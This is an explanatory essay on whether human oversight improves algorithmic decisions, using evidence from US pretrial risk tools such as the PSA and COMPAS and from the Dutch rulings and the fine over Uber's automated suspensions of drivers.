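Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release someone after an arrest. According to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the tool uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender. Each of these nine facts is worth a certain number of points. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), the designers apparently derived the points from past cases by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded them to whole numbers.

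The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction uses its own table to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. The formula is the same everywhere, but local officials decide what level of risk leads to each recommendation.

A judge usually sees more than the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report from a large mid-Atlantic city that uses a similar tool. The defendant scored 4 for risk of a new arrest and 5 for risk of missing court, and the recommendation was release with regular in-person check-ins. The judge could also read in the report that the defendant was homeless and charged with endangering children, and that a court officer wanted a harsher decision.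 The formula used none of this information. If judges can improve on the score, they presumably do so by using facts like these.

COMPAS, a commercial tool, is less transparent because its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the weights it gives to different factors as a trade secret. The tool combines a defendant's criminal file with answers from an interview. The judge receives a chart with three bars, each scored from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

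None of these tools predicts very well. Researchers often measure them by how often they give a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who did not. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, in which the figure ranged from 64 to 73 percent. A judge therefore has good reason to doubt a score, but she needs some way of knowing when it is wrong.

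### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three measures, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or for how long.

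The judge gave three reasons for refusing probation: the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision, and risk tools that "suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and the formula took account of his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

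On the secrecy of the formula, the Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the sentencing judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of the answers. This is a limited kind of contestability. Loomis could deny an arrest, but he could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he did not know the weight.

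The court accepted that a score based on group data would raise a due process problem if it alone determined the sentence, but saw no such problem when the score was one factor among several. It also allowed the use of gender, reasoning that men reoffend more often than women and that a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. Loomis had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the American constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, so the court did not decide that question.

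The ruling came with conditions. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that

- the company has kept its method secret,
- the score identifies groups at high risk, not particular individuals,
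- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk,
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and
- its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The weak point is the test of whether a score was decisive. The trial judge had named the risk tools when he ruled out probation, but he later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the Supreme Court accepted this. No one could check his claim, though he may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. A judge who had been swayed by the scores might sincerely say the same thing. The Colombian ruling on ChatGPT has the same difficulty.

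Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that depends mainly on how the judge thinks about the score. More worryingly, Justice Abrahamson wrote in her own opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, but still turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The justices thus allowed a tool they did not understand because a trial judge would make the final decision, even though that judge probably understood it no better.

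### What detained people would have done

Whether the last word helps is a factual question, and it is hard to answer because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and police arrest 12 of them again, a rate of 15 percent. The score would also have released 80 people, but not quite the same ones. They agree on 70, of whom 9 are arrested again. The other ten people whom the score would have released are in jail. If all ten would have behaved, the score's rate is 9 in 80, or 11 percent, and it beats the judge. If all ten would have offended, its rate is 19 in 80, or 24 percent, and the judge is much better. (These figures are invented.)

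Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot solve it by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score did not reflect.

Researchers have two main ways around this. They can show the score to judges in a random half of cases and compare the results, or they can use the more or less random assignment of cases to judges in many courts. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict colleague would have jailed, so researchers can learn from her cases what such people do. Without this second method, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded from their data only that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was somewhere between 0 and 98 percent.

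### The trials in Dane County and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, commissioners are the court officials who decide, soon after an arrest, whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which costs nothing. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a research team from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran an experiment there with the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how clerks calculated a score in every case but gave it to the commissioner in only a randomly selected half.

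Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They counted a decision as wrong if the commissioner demanded cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or released someone on a signature bond who then missed court or committed a crime. The commissioners' decisions matched the score's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they did not see the score and in about 75 percent when they did. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

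The county would apparently not have done better by following the score every time. In cases where commissioners could not see the PSA's recommendation, it was cash bail 36 percent of the time, but the commissioners demanded cash only 25 percent of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations would have produced more false positives, meaning people who had to find money for bail although they would have behaved without it, especially among non-white defendants. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioners. Stronger models now exist, but they too would have only a dozen facts to work with.

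The final results, like the earlier ones, showed little effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score did change some decisions. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent when commissioners saw the score. But new criminal activity was almost identical in the two groups, at 28 percent with the score and 27 percent without. The trial also found no effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

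Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the PSA did not distinguish well between people in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than those with low ones. The second is that bail may have little effect on what defendants do. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay. If that is right, neither a better score nor a better judge could have improved the results much, although the decision still mattered to the defendants who had to find the money.

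The trial may understate the score's effect because the same commissioners handled cases with and without it. They could have learned from the score and applied what they learned to cases where they didn't see it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can distort the measured effect.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing in the county where, by the official's own account, the score was the deciding factor. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official had full authority and had heard both sides. He called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

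A larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing, had a different result. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests and found that the judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When judges did not see the score, they required cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 53 percent of all cases. This fell to 46 percent when they saw it. Human discretion therefore exposed defendants in Utah to bail that the tool did not recommend, whereas in Dane County it had protected them from a harsh recommendation. A legislature that requires a human final decision cannot predict from that requirement alone which effect it will have.

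According to Imai and colleagues, whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how one values the possible mistakes. They assign weights to a new crime, to bail itself and to bail that proves unnecessary, then vary those weights. Generally, the more weight they give to the harm of cash bail, the better the decisions made with the score look.

They also criticise risk scores in general. A defendant may obey the law with or without bail, offend with or without it, offend only without it, or offend only because of it, for instance after losing a job while in jail. A conventional score estimates what will happen without bail, so it cannot distinguish a defendant whom bail would stop from offending from one who would offend either way. A judge who considers only how dangerous someone is has the same problem.

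### Kentucky and Virginia

Trials last a few years at most, but data from Kentucky show what can happen over a longer period. In 2011 the state made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson compared practice before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million criminal cases. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reports. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

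A comparison over time cannot exclude other causes, so the work of Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, is a useful check. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) summarises the design. Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From that month, they also received a recommendation, but only when the score was below a certain cut-off. Albright could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score itself. For cases near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

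Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can say the decision followed official advice. One argument for requiring a human decision is that a human can answer for it. If Albright is right, a recommendation makes judges feel less answerable, even though their legal responsibility is unchanged. In Kentucky that led to more releases, but a harsh recommendation could protect a judge in the same way.

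Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used the two states as case studies and concluded that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Their later work on Virginia, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the recommendations and that the score's influence declined over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the score, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, an assumption that selective labels make doubtful.

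When Virginia judges departed from the score, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Some judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers did not, but bias is an obvious possibility. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes 2019 research that found judges tended to read a "moderate risk" label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. A tool that treated both groups identically would not have prevented this, because the difference arose when judges interpreted the label.

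Judges also varied widely in their use of the score and were divided in their opinions of it, according to *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges. Two offenders with the same score could therefore receive different sentences only because one judge trusted the tool and another did not.

### When judges overrule the score

In the most detailed study of overruling, Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

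A judge who releases more people will see more of them arrested, even if she is excellent at picking the safest. To compare judges fairly with an algorithm, Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate constant. If a judge released 83 percent of her defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 83 percent with the lowest scores, so a worse result meant that she had chosen the wrong people to release.

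To estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had decided, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants with scores low enough for the algorithm to release them, they measured how misconduct changed from the strictest judges to the most lenient, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released all of them. This assumes the trend would continue, but the results were similar when they extended it in several different ways.

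On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen exceptions at random.

This finding may be consistent with the Dane County trial, where the score alone did worse than the officials, because the two studies measured different things. The Dane County researchers evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, which depended on a local threshold that called for cash bail rather often. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the threshold and tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse advice if the county has set the threshold too low. The courts also differed.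 In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, so a judge who listened longer might have more to add.

Part of the reason most judges override the algorithm so badly seems to be that vivid facts distract them. In this city, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else, on release before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar findings from earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent, and a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges,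 presumably because it had learned their general rules without their lapses.

These results weaken the argument from individual justice, at least for bail. As Binns argued, a human can notice a fact that the model lacks, but most of the judges had such facts and made worse decisions because of them.

### Green's case against human oversight

Judges in these courts show little sign of automation bias, the usual worry about decision support. They often override the risk score, and in Virginia they paid less attention to it over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

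However, the wording of the recommendation also influenced judges. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although people just on either side of that score differ very little in risk. Judges can defer too much in some cases and too little in others, and neither is visible in an average override rate.

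Ben Green's objection to human oversight covers both errors. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) he argues roughly as follows:

1. Governments justify the use of risky algorithms by promising that a person will catch errors, correct bias and allow for unusual cases.
2. The great majority of studies suggest that people cannot do this reliably.
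3. The promise therefore gives a false sense of security, and makes it easier to adopt tools that would be unacceptable without it.
4. It also shifts responsibility away from the vendors and policymakers who chose the tool, and towards the person who operates it.

Green concludes that such policies legitimise flawed tools, and *Loomis* closely fits his description. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including its secrecy, possible racial bias and the lack of testing in Wisconsin, but permitted its use because a judge would weigh the score alongside other factors.

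There is some evidence that scores also legitimise judges' decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked the scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased pressures from caseloads and public scrutiny. This makes the justification circular, because the law defends the use of scores on the ground that a judge makes the final decision.

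Elections seem to make this worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed in the meantime, so the accountability that defenders of human judges often cite changed who went to jail without making the public noticeably safer.

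The best reply to Green is that 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. His second premise is about people in general, but a policy can give some officials more discretion than others. If a court could identify its skilled judges, it could let them override the algorithm freely, train the others and restrict the worst. Angelova and colleagues suggest such policies.

The skilled judges would be difficult to identify. They resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The only clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. But judges who knew that their discretion depended on such a survey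 would soon learn which answers to give.

A judge's record of results would be more reliable, but it takes a long time to build. The 62 judges averaged about 110 overrides each over almost three and a half years. With so few overrides, luck would make some poor judges look good. The court would also need random assignment of cases and consistent records of every score, recommendation, decision and outcome, so this form of human oversight depends on traceability. Few of the policies that require a human in the loop also require anything like this.

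The Dane County trial shows that Green's argument also has a limit. The human officials there did better than the tool would have done alone, so removing them would have led to more unnecessary bail. The sensible conclusion from his evidence is that a government should keep the overseers but show that they and the tool work well together before using them.

### ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS

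In May 2016, two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool wrongly rated 45 percent of Black people as higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it wrongly rated white people as low-risk more often than Black people. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the Wisconsin justices cited the analysis. The analysis is one reason for the warning about minority offenders.

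Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a high score meant the same thing for everyone. Among the people COMPAS rated as higher-risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. A judge would therefore have no reason to read a high score differently according to the defendant's race.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs four quantities, each calculated separately for one group:

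- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe's defence was that this is equal across groups.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags. ProPublica's main complaint was that this is unequal.

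Take a group of *N* people.

1. The number who reoffend is *N* × *p*. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the correct flags number *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR).
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, and wrong flags are the remaining share, 1 − PPV. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
3. The wrong flags number *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The number who do not reoffend is *N* × (1 − *p*). Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

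**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Now suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.35 in two groups, but half of group A reoffends and only 30 percent of group B. The last two factors are the same for both: 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 0.433. For group A, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the false positive rate is 43 percent. For group B it is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, and the rate is 19 percent. With 1,200 people in each group, the numbers look like this:

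| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 390 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 260 | 156 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the other group. This gap is close to the one ProPublica found, even though the calculation here involves no prejudice.

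The tool's designers could remove this inequality only by moving it to a different measure. If they kept flags 60 percent reliable and lowered group A's false positive rate to 19 percent, then by the formula the tool would miss 72 percent of group A's reoffenders and still miss 35 percent of group B's. All three measures can be equal in a useful tool only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and neither condition holds in any court.

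### What the formula leaves open

The result applies to people as well as software. If a judge's predictions were equally reliable for both groups and she missed the same share of reoffenders in each, her false positive rates would differ by just as much as the software's. Giving her the final decision leaves the conflict in place and makes the difference harder to see, because judges do not usually write down predictions that others could check.

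The formula also does not show that COMPAS was fair. It takes the base rates as given, and those rates usually count arrests or convictions rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a score that predicts the records accurately will reproduce the exaggeration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that missed court dates are a safer measure because they depend less on policing. Leaving race out of a score does not guarantee fairness either, because other factors can be correlated with race. The PSA uses age, for example, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger.

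Which measure should count is a moral question, and the answer depends on whose position one considers. A judge wants a score that means the same for everyone in front of her. A defendant who would not reoffend cares about his chance of being wrongly flagged, and may not be reassured that the flags are equally reliable on average. Both can appeal to the principle that like cases be treated alike, but the judge would compare people with the same score, while the defendant would compare people who would not reoffend.

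The law limits the remedies. A court could bring the false positive rates closer together by using a higher threshold for Black defendants, but it would then be treating people with the same score differently because of their race, which is direct discrimination on its face. Judges face the same difficulty with the warning that *Loomis* requires, which states that the score may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk but includes no guidance on how to respond. A judge who discounts the scores of Black defendants is taking race into account, but may be passing on a bias by ignoring the warning.

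A jurisdiction has more freedom to decide what happens to people who are flagged. A false positive does much more harm if it leads to jail than if it leads to a reminder of the court date. The skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city relied less on cash bail than their colleagues and more on conditions such as addiction treatment or counselling. Measures like these would not make the false positive rates more equal, but people who were wrongly flagged would lose much less.

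## Uber's deactivated drivers: when a human has really decided

Judges who set bail clearly make the decision, even when they follow a score. When Uber, the ride-hailing company, shut drivers out of its app, the dispute was about whether any person had made the decision. Uber says its staff review the cases its software flags. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority found that software had blocked drivers without any human involvement. Three years earlier, a Dutch appeal court had considered the cases of four drivers in which employees did take part. For three of them, it found no proof that the employees' role was more than a formality.

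### The complaint and the fine

Uber drivers get all their Uber jobs through the app, so a driver whose account is blocked immediately stops earning from the company. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of a group of drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* counts 171 drivers in the group and dates the incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

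The software monitored drivers' behaviour and passengers' ratings of them. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that it flagged drivers for suspected fraud if, for example, it calculated that they had taken a needless detour to increase the fare or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block. Low ratings also led to a temporary block, and to a permanent one if they stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in any of these decisions. A driver who took a detour around a closed road could therefore be blocked and lose an evening's income before anyone checked the reason for the detour.

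In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. PPC Land calculates that this is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the 4 percent maximum. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." By that standard, a check after the driver has lost the income comes too late.

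Uber replied that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The ​latter claim contradicts the regulator's finding about low ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a weaker claim, that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This suggests that it once did, although the wording may be the reporter's.

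Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to more than €6.5 million for each of them. But the count of 126 covers only one of the years in question and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the practice harmed.

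Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision. The regulator says that Uber has stopped the violations. The fine may well change, since PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis showing that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. A court could reduce the fine and still agree that Uber broke the law.

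If the regulator's facts are right, no person looked at the accounts, and its case is legally simple. It would have been harder if an employee had clicked "confirm" each time. Drivers in another dispute had already asked the Amsterdam courts whether such a click counts as a human decision.

### Four drivers in Amsterdam

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. According to van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, it accused some of posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to see which rides were worth most before accepting them. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that the software only sent a signal, which a specialised team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

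On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account and found meaningful human intervention. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain that the drivers had not contested Uber's account, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. They considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions.

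Weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result for six other drivers in a default judgment. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that Uber failed to appear on 24 February, and that the court then ordered it to reinstate the drivers because their dismissals were "based solely on automated processing". In both cases the court accepted one side's account because the other side had not disputed it, so neither ruling is strong evidence of what Uber's employees actually did.

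The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the evidence more closely. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber presented a procedure in which software called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the risk team then had to look at other facts and circumstances before confirming or rejecting the suspicion.

The court found too little evidence that Uber's employees had really made the decisions. Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted those drivers or asked for their side. The employees worked in Krakow, and Uber had not made their qualifications and level of knowledge clear, according to a passage of the judgment in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*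 reports that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had based a decision on a conversation with a blocked driver. The court concluded that the reviews were not shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023) in a summary by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

The court therefore treated these three decisions as solely automated. It ruled differently on the remaining driver because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. An interview shows that the interviewer had some information besides the software's output, though it does not prove that she had an open mind.

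The court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees did not approve everything put in front of them, but it did not establish that they did. In practice, this makes the company prove that its review was real, which seems right because only the company knows who opened the file and for how long. Uber told TechCrunch that it has robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concern a few British drivers in very specific circumstances.

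The drivers also won the right to an explanation, but enforcing it was difficult. The Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) quotes the court's requirement that Uber disclose the factors behind the decision and their weight "at an aggregate level". Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that Uber could protect them by giving partial information, so refusing to give any was disproportionate.

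Six months later, the District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had supplied only more details of the human review and nothing about the profiling or the logic of the software. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

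### A test of meaningful human involvement

The appeal court's questions closely follow European guidance. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under the guidelines, rubber-stamping an automated decision does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision", as IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* reports. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person supplies.

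The Dutch regulator went further in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's summary, reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must do so when the case calls for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's institutions handle personal data, warned in a paper on human oversight the same year that placing a person in the process does not by itself make oversight effective.

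Together with the Amsterdam judgment, this guidance shows what the four conditions of meaningful human involvement require in practice, and supports adding a fifth, a record of overrides:

- *Authority.* The reviewer can clear the driver without asking a manager, and does not suffer for doing so. A target for confirmed fraud cases would undermine this.
- *Information.* She sees the trips and the rule that raised the suspicion, and she hears from the driver. A score alone is not enough.
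- *Competence.* She knows how the software goes wrong and what honest driving looks like in that city.
- *Time.* She can read the file and follow up anything odd before she has to decide.
- *A record of overrides.* The company records how often reviewers disagree with the software, and why.

The guidelines explicitly name authority and competence, and reviewers can't assess the data thoroughly without time. A reviewer can do excellent work without keeping a record, but then the company can't prove it, which was Uber's difficulty in Amsterdam. A record also helps to show whether reviewers improve the decisions, and the American bail studies are a reason not to assume that they do.

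### A reviewer with 300 accounts a day

Suppose one employee has to review 300 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day (these figures are invented). Even without a break, she has 96 seconds for each. She can read the alert and perhaps look at one trip on a map, but she cannot call the driver or wait for a reply. However senior or well trained she is, her review fails the test because she has too little time, which also leaves her with too little information.

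If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 300 accounts take 75 hours, so the company needs ten reviewers, or nineteen if two people must examine each account. At €40 an hour, a review by two people costs €20. That is probably much less than a driver loses in a week without work, so cost is a weak reason to leave such decisions to software. Delay is a better reason, because a driver who is cheating can continue until someone reviews the account.

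The company could also reduce the number of blocks. Perhaps only 30 of the 300 alerts are serious enough to justify one, and in the other cases the software could send the driver a request for an explanation. One reviewer could then spend 15 minutes on each of the 30 and finish in seven and a half hours.

If a reviewer clears 3 of the 300 accounts the software flagged, the software may have been right 99 percent of the time, or she may have missed most of its mistakes. The company can find out which by secretly adding to her queue, say, 20 accounts that a more careful team has already cleared. If she confirms the accusation against 18 of them, her review protects few wrongly accused drivers.

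A human final decision is much harder to provide when the decisions are small and constant. In 2023 the Court of Appeal also found that Uber's pricing system, taken as a whole, affects drivers considerably, because each fare helps determine their income. A foundation has now brought a collective action over pay and ride allocation on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that the pricing and allocation systems both break Article 22. Economists hired by the foundation provisionally estimate that 48 percent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested these figures.

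Even if the foundation is right, people could not sensibly approve every fare before a driver sees it. They could instead set the pricing rules, check how the rules affect earnings and resolve individual complaints. This might protect drivers' income better than having someone review each fare, but a human would not make the final decision in each case.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Under the GDPR, the question is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision. Article 14 of the AI Act covers an earlier stage and requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the software. The design matters because a reviewer in Krakow cannot examine a fact that her screen does not show. Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act lists systems that monitor workers or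 help to end their contracts as high-risk, so these duties should cover software like Uber's once they take effect in December 2027.

Article 14's strictest rule covers identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uber's rule that two employees must agree resembles this one, and its value depends on how they work. Suppose a hurried reviewer wrongly confirms 90 percent of mistaken alerts and a careful one confirms 20 percent. If their errors are independent, two hurried reviewers will both confirm 81 percent of the mistakes, and two careful ones only 4 percent. Requiring two people to agree therefore helps most when the individual reviews are already good, and it doesn't help at all if the second reviewer copies the first.

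### Three laws for a blocked driver

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers cases like Uber's, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it has no exception for consent or for what a contract requires. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

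Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under EU law, a driver in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The directive also does not explain in detail how much thought counts as taking a decision, so the five-part test is still needed.

Britain has moved in the other direction. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed solely automated decisions unless they involve sensitive data. The company must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

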